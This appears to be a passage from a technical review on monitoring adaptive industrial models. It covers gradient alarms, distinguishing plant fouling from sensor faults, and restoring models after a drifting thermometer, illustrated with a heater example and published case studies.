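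Wang and colleagues tested the charts on a simulated fluid catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products with a hot powdered catalyst. The model had 12 inputs and 11 outputs. After 950 one-minute samples, they reduced the flow of regenerated catalyst by 1%. At the first update after the fault, both charts showed the largest changes in coefficients linking the catalyst level in the standpipe, the vertical pipe that returns the catalyst, to other variables. These included the flow of recycled slurry and three measurements of the air blower that helps circulate the catalyst. They judged this a correct diagnosis because reducing the catalyst flow changes the level in the standpipe. They preferred the PLS chart because it displayed 132 coefficients, compared with 276 on the PCA chart.

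Such a chart may not separate a plant fault from a sensor fault, because a single update in recursive least squares depends only on the current inputs and residual. For the heater, a steam flow of 10 kg a minute and a residual of −2 °C produce the same update to θ and c whether the heater has fouled or the thermometer reads low. Only the sum of updates at different steam flows can distinguish the two.

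With several outputs, the chart's columns add information by showing which outputs no longer match their predictions. But a biased level sensor on the standpipe would also produce its largest changes in the standpipe level column. The test included one plant fault and no sensor fault, so it does not show how an operator could tell the two apart.

### Monitoring the score vector

Zhang and colleagues turned gradient monitoring into a general procedure for supervised learning models, including neural networks. They start from the fact that, if the model is correct, the score vector at the true parameters averages zero for any inputs. If the relation between inputs and output changes, the average generally moves away from zero, at least for small changes and identifiable parameters. A change in the inputs alone does not move it, so running the heater at a higher steam flow leaves the mean score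 at zero as long as ŷ = 2u still holds.

The procedure has three stages. Engineers begin by fitting a model to past data and checking the score vectors for signs that the relation was already changing. If it was, they discard the affected data or add inputs that explain the change, then refit the model.

They then divide the stable data into an earlier and a later part, fit the final model to the earlier part and freeze it. For each later observation, they calculate the score vector s(t) at the frozen parameters and smooth it:

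z(t) = λs(t) + (1 − λ)z(t − 1)

T²(t) = (z(t) − s̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z(t) − s̄).

Here s̄ is the average score in the later part of the stable data and Σ is the covariance of the scores in the earlier part. The alarm limit is a high percentile of T² in the later part. Zhang and colleagues keep the two parts separate because calculating Σ and the limit from the same data would make the limit too low and cause false alarms.

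After an alarm, engineers apply Fisher decoupling and plot a separate chart for each parameter. These charts also help when T² rises because the inputs have become more variable, which can happen even if the relation has not changed.

The main test used records of 196,587 credit card customers from 2003 to 2008. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used ten facts about each applicant to predict default within nine months. Zhang and colleagues fitted the models to data up to the end of 2005, used data from 2006 to set the charts' limits, and monitored from January 2007. For the logistic regression, the score chart signalled consistently from about March 2007, while a chart of classification errors did so only from about January 2008. The neural network gave very similar results.

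Decoupling also changed the diagnosis. The raw chart for the model's intercept showed no clear trend, but the decoupled chart showed a steady rise, which meant customers with the same recorded characteristics had become more likely to default. Two of the input credit scores had a correlation of 0.45, and the raw charts for their coefficients looked alike. After decoupling, one coefficient clearly fell and the other followed a different, milder pattern.

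In the credit data, the rising intercept reflected a real change in borrowers' behaviour. On a plant, the same pattern could come from a biased instrument or from something the model leaves out, such as a constant loss of heat. The score vector's mean can change whenever the relation between the recorded inputs and the recorded output changes, and both fouling and a faulty output sensor change that relation. This sensitivity makes the method good at detecting changes, but a change in the mean does not by itself identify a sensor fault.

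Zhang and colleagues intend the individual-parameter charts mainly for models whose parameters have a meaning, such as linear and logistic regression. For a deep neural network, they suggest charting only the last layer. That layer's offset would respond to a constant bias in the output sensor. However, other weights can have the same effect as an offset if the features they multiply hardly vary, as happens when steam flow is constant.

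### A gradient alarm that triggers an update

In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) use the gradient alarm to decide when an adaptive model should learn. Their model is a neural network that predicts a range of future values for a controller. They add a final linear layer that initially copies its input to its output, and monitor the gradient of the one-step prediction loss with respect to that layer.

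When T² passes its limit, the live model keeps running while the system collects a batch of new data. The system trains an idle copy of the model on this batch using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It then collects more data and compares the two models' prediction losses. The idle copy replaces the live model only if its average loss is lower at the 5% significance level. Because successive readings are dependent, the test resamples the loss differences in short blocks. If three attempts in a row fail, the system can stop and request human help. After each replacement, the system recalibrates the alarm for the new model.

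The test used a simulated system with two state variables and sudden changes at steps 200 and 1,500. In the run described in detail, the alarm responded within 7 steps of the first change and 13 steps of the second, and the updated models replaced the old ones about 150 steps after each alarm. The alarm then needed another 700 steps of data for recalibration, so it was unavailable for about 1,700 of the run's 3,000 steps. If a sensor drifted during recalibration, its error would be included in the alarm's new baseline.

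The training method also affected later alarms. In 30 runs with low-rank adaptation, the alarm caught every change, and 3 runs had false alarms after the second change. When the system retrained all the weights, the alarm missed the second change in 9 runs. When it retrained only the last layer, 23 runs had false alarms after the second change.

The second test simulated a metal 3D printer that melts steel with a laser. Over 200 steps, Chen and colleagues gradually replaced 7.3% of the steel with a different grade. The alarm came 239 steps after the change began. Without limits on the depth of the melted metal, the average temperature error was 35 K with their method, 57 K with a fixed model and 43 K with a model that updated at every step. Another alarm came later, although the material had not changed again. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the rising print nozzle, which took the model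 outside the conditions in its latest training batch. A gradient alarm can therefore also occur when the plant and sensors are unchanged but the model extrapolates badly.

To save data and computing time, Chen and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the gradient's covariance matrix. This suits detection, and in a separate benchmark it gave the shortest delays and the fewest false alarms. It does not suit diagnosis, because for the heater the off-diagonal entries of M separate the causes. Dividing each entry of the gradient by the matching diagonal entry and reversing the sign gives (−0.2, −2.5) for fouling and (−0.15, −2) for thermometer bias, and these directions are still only 0.2 degrees apart. Chen and colleagues say they have not yet demonstrated the use of gradients for diagnosis.

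### What the acceptance test does with a biased sensor

Chen and colleagues changed only the simulated processes, not the sensors. The heater example illustrates how their acceptance test would probably treat a thermometer that consistently reads 2 °C low. For simplicity, the example replaces their loss with half the squared residual and assumes thermometer noise of 0.5 °C.

The live model still has θ = 2 and c = 0, which is correct for the real heater. Its average loss on the new readings is 2.125. The idle copy has learned c = −2, which is wrong for the heater but matches the thermometer, so its average loss is 0.125. With 30 validation readings, the number in their first test, the difference in average loss is about 11 standard errors from zero. The test would accept the faulty update almost every time. Even with a bias of 0.3 °C, it would accept the update about half the time.

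Fresh data do not help, because they come from the same thermometer. After the replacement, the recalibrated alarm treats the biased readings as normal.

The acceptance test protects against faults that end quickly. If the thermometer reads 2 °C low during the training batch and recovers before the validation batch, the idle copy has the higher loss, so the test rejects it. The limit of three failed attempts also helps only with faults that make the readings hard to predict, which a steady bias does not do.

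Two changes would make the scheme safer. Engineers could calculate the decoupled gradient at the live model before training starts, and hold back the update if the offset has shifted but θ has not. This would catch the biased thermometer if the steam flow varied enough. They could also check the idle copy against a reference thermometer before accepting it.

### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no published test of a gradient monitor on matched examples of plant drift and sensor faults. The closest test, by Kumar and colleagues, included simulated fouling but no faulty thermometer. The heater calculation shows that gradients can be used to distinguish drift from sensor faults in principle, but it is still unclear whether this works on a realistic plant.

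A suitable experiment would use a simulator or test rig that provides the true temperature. It should pair each fouling run with a thermometer-fault run that produces the same average residual and develops at the same speed. On the heater, fouling to θ = 1.8 lowers the average rise by 2.5 °C, so the paired run would use a thermometer that reads 2.5 °C low. Without this pairing, a monitor could score well just by learning that one kind of event is larger or faster than the other. In runs with feedback control, the researchers would have to add the fault before the reading reaches the controller, so that the plant responds to it.

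The runs should include sudden and slow changes, some with fouling and sensor drift together, and some with wrong gains in the measured rise. If a monitor confidently names a cause in the runs with wrong gains, its answer is not based on evidence. The score should distinguish right answers, wrong answers and correct reports that the cause cannot be determined. About 400 matched pairs would measure an error rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points.

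A test of whether gradients can reveal a sensor fault should compare the gradient at the current model, the gradient at a frozen reference, and a refit to recent data. In a linear model, the frozen-reference gradient and the refit give the same answer. In a neural network, refitting takes longer and the parameters have no physical meaning, and whether gradients add information beyond a refit is an open question.

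The choice of steam flows would strongly affect the result. In *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026) choose a plant's inputs to make small parameter changes easier to detect. From a list of possible changes, including changes in how the sensors respond to the plant, their method maximises the evidence for the one that is hardest to detect, within a limit on the size of the input. They report that it outperformed passive monitoring on a simulated mechanical system.

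Detecting a change and identifying its cause can require different inputs. Suppose the heater fouls and its steam flow cannot exceed 15 kg a minute. A constant flow of 15 gives the strongest evidence that something has changed, but no evidence about whether the change is in the plant or the sensor. Alternating between 10 and 15 weakens detection by about a quarter but makes it possible to distinguish the two causes. An experiment to identify the cause should therefore use inputs that maximise the difference between what the two explanations predict.

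The heater calculation predicts the result of such an experiment for a linear model. The table gives the approximate chance of choosing the wrong cause for the matched pair, with 40 independent readings, noise of 0.5 °C and an average steam flow of 12.5 kg a minute.

| Steam flow alternates by | Fouling or thermometer bias | Fouling or wrong gain in the measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
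| ±0.1 kg a minute | 45% | 50% |
| ±0.5 kg a minute | 26% | 50% |
| ±1 kg a minute | 10% | 50% |
| ±2.5 kg a minute | 0.1% | 50% |

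## What to do after a faulty sensor has been found

Repairing a faulty sensor does not correct a model that has already learned from its readings. Suppose a routine check finds the heater's outlet thermometer reading 2 °C low, after drifting by 1 °C every 20 days for 40 days. Over the same period, fouling has reduced the heating by 1 °C at 20 kg of steam a minute, so the true θ has fallen from 2 to 1.95. The adaptive model has learned both changes, and its θ is 1.85. When a technician corrects the thermometer, the reading rises by 2 °C and the model shows a residual of +2 °C, even though the thermometer is now correct.

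With the gain of 0.02 used earlier, the heater's model would recover by itself in about two and a half hours. But an update gate set at 1.5 °C would reject most of the correct readings. Models with a longer memory recover slowly even without a gate, and a neural network may keep the error at operating points where the plant seldom runs.

### Returning the model to a clean version

Engineers should stop updating the model before anyone adjusts the sensor. Otherwise the model will learn from a mixture of faulty and corrected readings. The technician should also record the size of the error before correcting it, because the adjustment destroys the best evidence of how large it was.

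The next task is to estimate when the fault began. The last calibration check that the thermometer passed gives the earliest likely date. For a sudden fault, the first alarm is usually close to the start, so Bagla and colleagues could restart their filter from just before the alarm. For the heater's slow drift, even an alarm on a frozen reference comes 30 days after the drift begins. A model restored from the day before that alarm would still contain an error of almost 1.5 °C.

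An independent record gives a better date for the start of the drift. If the heater has a second thermometer, engineers can use the stored difference between the two readings. They try each day as a possible start, fitting a flat line to the differences before it and a sloping line to those after it. The day with the smallest squared misfit is the best estimate. If the daily averages scatter independently by 0.1 °C and the drift is steady, this estimate is accurate to within a day or two.

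Engineers restore a version of the model saved before the fault began, together with its means, standard deviations and alarm limits, since the fault may have affected all of these in the current version. Going back too far is safer than not going back far enough, because it only adds to the relearning, while a version that is too recent keeps some of the fault's effects.

The restored model doesn't account for fouling since it was saved, so it has to be retrained on clean data. Engineers can replay the stored readings with the second thermometer's in place of the faulty one's. The other instruments' records are still usable even if the controller reacted to the false temperature, because they correctly show how the plant responded. Without a second thermometer, engineers can subtract the estimated drift from the faulty record, but dating the start of the drift five days late would leave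 errors of up to 0.25 °C in the corrected readings. They can also wait for new readings from the repaired thermometer.

Before updates resume, the relearned model should predict some post-repair readings that were left out of its training data. For the heater, it should predict a rise of about 39 °C at 20 kg of steam a minute.

### Why a late verdict is costly

Every model update made since the fault began is suspect, including those that correctly tracked changes in the plant. The table continues the example. Both rates are unchanged, and the temperatures are for 20 kg of steam a minute.

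| Fault found after | Suspect updates | Thermometer error in the current model | Real fouling missing from the restored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 14,400 | 0.5 °C | 0.25 °C |
| 40 days | 57,600 | 2 °C | 1 °C |
| 120 days | 172,800 | 6 °C | 3 °C |

Here the restored model is more accurate than the current one. If the heater fouled faster than the thermometer drifted, the restored model would be less accurate until it had relearned the fouling.

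Relearning after a repair can be slow. Each update of the Dow soft sensor used 3,000 hours of data, and collecting that much new data would take about four months. If the fault is found late, there may also be no clean backup of the model to restore. A plant that keeps daily copies for 30 days, for example, has none from before a fault that began 40 days ago.

### Replacement values

The plant often has to keep running while the sensor is out of service. The missing reading can be replaced with an estimate calculated from the healthy sensors, called a replacement value. In the heater example, engineers should restore the model before using it to calculate this value. With θ = 1.85, the controller would supply 21.6 kg of steam a minute to reach an estimated rise of 40 °C, and the liquid would leave at about 62 °C instead of the 59 °C it would reach with the restored θ = 2.

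Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela (2011), in *Data-Based, Fault-Tolerant Model Predictive Control of a Complex Industrial Dearomatization Process*, phase the replacement in gradually. They simulated a refinery unit that removes aromatic compounds, and used partial least squares to estimate each measurement. A counter c rises by one at every time step in which the reading and the estimate disagree too much, and falls by one otherwise. Between a lower limit c₁ and an upper limit c₂, the controller receives

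reading − L × (reading − estimate), with L = (c − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁).

When the counter is above c₂, L stays at 1 and the controller receives only the estimate. Suppose the lower limit is 5, c₂ is 15, the thermometer reads 55 °C and the estimate is 60 °C. After ten steps of disagreement, L is 0.5 and the controller receives 57.5 °C. A brief false alarm therefore does little harm, but a real fault still partly affects the controller until the counter reaches c₂.

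One method replaces the faulty sensor's reading with a model's estimate. In simulations, it countered faults in analysers, flow meters and thermometers. But if the plant had changed and the sensor was working, the method would replace a correct reading with an estimate from an outdated model.

### Training a model on its own estimates

An adaptive model must not learn from its own replacement values. If the heater's model supplies θ̂u as the missing temperature rise, the residual is zero and θ̂ does not change, even if it is wrong. The heater may then lose several more degrees to fouling while the residual stays at zero.

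The model also appears to become more certain. Adding 300 replacement values to 100 real readings at similar steam flows halves the standard error of θ given by the usual formula, although the model has received no new information. Alarm limits calculated from recent residuals tighten too. If half the residuals in the window are zeros, their standard deviation falls by 29%, and a limit of 1.5 °C becomes about 1.1 °C. Ordinary noise in the repaired thermometer's readings may then set off an alarm.

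The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) warns in general terms that models that train themselves may overfit through a "reinforcement loop", so the process should involve a person. On a plant, the simplest protection is to mark every replacement value in the database as an estimate and leave it out of training. A reading from a second thermometer can still be used for training, because it contains new information about the heater.

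### Three estimates of yeast growth

A plant can prepare for sensor failures by running several estimates with separate inputs. Siegl, Brunner and colleagues (2022) did this for a tank of growing yeast in *Ensemble-based adaptive soft sensor for fault-tolerant biomass monitoring*. Drying and weighing the yeast takes more than three days, so they built three submodels to estimate its concentration. One uses the amount of base added to neutralise the acid the yeast produces, another uses the carbon dioxide in the exhaust gas, and the third uses the liquid's mid-infrared spectrum. The inputs are nearly independent, though the carbon dioxide submodel also uses the logged volume of base to calculate how much liquid is in the tank.

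Every 30 seconds, the soft sensor fits a line to each submodel's last 20 predictions and measures the scatter around that line. It also extends a line through its own last ten combined predictions, and drops any submodel that differs significantly from this extended line in a t-test at the 5% level. It averages the remaining submodels, giving less weight to those with unusually large scatter. If none remain, it uses the extended line.

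Siegl and colleagues ran five cultivations. They built the submodels from three and kept the other two, which contained real faults, for testing. They also added simulated faults to data they had already used. The table gives the root-mean-square error during each fault, in grams per litre.

| Fault | Base | Carbon dioxide | Infrared | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: base log lost | 4.41 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
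| Simulated: noisy infrared signal | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Simulated: lasting carbon dioxide error | 1.65 | 4.68 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Simulated: all three | 2.25 | 2.72 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Real: infrared sensor wrongly calibrated | 1.32 | 1.94 | 28.75 | 1.14 |
| Real: base log lost, infrared detector not cooled | 1.35 | 0.79 | 7.69 | 0.70 |

The combined estimate had a smaller error than every submodel in three of the six cases and avoided the very large errors in all six. This is valuable because operators cannot know in advance which submodel will fail. But the laboratory samples were two hours apart, so Siegl and colleagues had to interpolate between them to calculate these errors.

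The soft sensor tests its submodels against its own predictions from the previous five minutes. This helps when most of the submodels fail suddenly, but a slow drift could pull the combined estimate along with it and never fail the t-test. None of the six cases tested slow drift. In the last case, the faulty base submodel briefly regained weight when its rising value happened to cross the combined estimate.

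A submodel can be dropped even when no sensor has failed. Siegl and colleagues note that small changes in the yeast can also make a submodel unsuitable. They suggest recalibrating a submodel that has had no weight for some time. If engineers recalibrated it to the combined estimate instead of laboratory samples, it would no longer be an independent check.

### Retuning the controller at the Naantali refinery

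Engineers can also make the controller rely less on a suspect instrument. Sourander, Vermasvuori and colleagues tested this in May 2007 on a working solvent unit at Finland's Naantali refinery, as reported in *Fault Tolerant Control for a Dearomatisation Process* (2009). One analyser measures the temperature at which the solvent starts to boil and gives a result about every 40 minutes. Another measures the flashpoint, the temperature at which the vapour ignites, about every two minutes. If an analyser reads too high, the controller cools the distillation column, and the product may fall below its specification. The refinery must then reprocess it or sell it at a lower price as diesel.

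Several models estimate each analyser's result from column temperatures, pressures and other measurements. The system signals a fault only when a cumulative sum of the differences exceeds its limit for every model. It also calculates how reliable the signal is, and that determines the response:

| Reliability of the fault signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Moderate | The controller gives the analyser less weight, in up to three steps |
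| High | The controller ignores the analyser and relies on its own model |
| High, with the analyser reading too high | The controller also shifts its target by the estimated error |

The first response ends automatically if the sensor is no longer suspect, so it can start before the fault is certain. Confirming the fault can mean waiting another 40 minutes for a boiling-point result.

Sourander and colleagues introduced 12 artificial faults, three sudden and nine drifting, and the system detected all of them. In one test, they raised the boiling-point reading by 4.5 °C in four steps. The controller began to give the analyser less weight after 72 minutes. After the next result, it stopped using the analyser and shifted its target, which almost cancelled the false drop in column temperature.

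In another test, they lowered the flashpoint reading by 0.1 °C every five minutes. The system detected the fault when the error reached 2.3 °C, just under two hours after it began. After they removed the error, the fault signal cleared in 12 minutes, and the column temperature returned to its original level 8 minutes later. They report that the responses prevented off-specification production in every case they studied. They also say that the system cancelled its response to false signals without serious consequences, but they do not say how many false signals there were.

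These results come from a real plant, but the flashpoint drift was more than 500 times as fast as the heater thermometer's drift of 1 °C in 20 days. A slower fault would have more chances to go undetected, because the system recalculates the normal average of the differences after a change of feed, and an error already present then could become part of the baseline. The controller's prediction models also adjust to match the analysers. Ignoring a faulty analyser stops further damage, and shifting the target compensates for some of the damage already done, but neither restores an earlier version of the prediction models.

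### Checks and records that people must keep

Recovery depends on independent evidence that software cannot supply. Technicians have to check instruments against a reference, and laboratory staff have to analyse samples, including some whose results are never used to update the model. While an analyser is out of service, sample results also show whether the values used in place of its readings are still accurate.

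Someone must also record each model change and the reason for it. For a model that updates every minute, a daily saved version is more practical than 1,440 separate entries. An entry for the heater might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | θ lowered from 1.96 to 1.95 |
| Reason | Gradual loss of heating, probably fouling |
| Data used | Thermometer A and steam flow meter, previous 24 hours |
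| Instrument evidence | Thermometer A within 0.3 °C of the reference six days ago |
| Version to restore | Copy saved after that check |

If thermometer A later proves faulty, this record shows which versions learned from it and which check it last passed.

Recent official guidance supports much of this. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, covers AI in systems that run physical equipment. It advises operators to maintain a known good state, so they can tell when to restore a backup, and to log the inputs and outputs of AI components. It also advises them to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems and to train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors. This voluntary guidance recommends continually refining models with new plant data, but it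 does not specifically require an instrument check before each update.

The IAEA gives more specific advice about instruments. If a model uses live sensor data for near-real-time decisions, it recommends that staff monitor the sensors for calibration drift or check their calibration periodically. For models that guide maintenance, it recommends keeping records of the training data and parameters. It adds that plants may need to keep raw reactor sensor data indefinitely to explain later failures. Engineers would need the same data to replay the period of a fault. The IAEA report presents expert opinion, not binding requirements.

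Nuclear regulators and companies have also examined a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises their conclusions. They wanted well-governed, representative data and several layers of protection, because explaining the AI's output would not be enough where safety is at stake. They also recommended work on standards for verifying and validating such systems.

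Medicines regulators have considered a stricter rule. According to the EU's medicines agency, EMA, the draft manufacturing guidance Annex 22 said manufacturers should not use adaptive models in critical applications. Ahead of a workshop in mid-2026, the agency was still considering responses to a consultation on the draft. Even under such a rule, a drifting instrument's error could enter a model whenever manufacturers retrained it.
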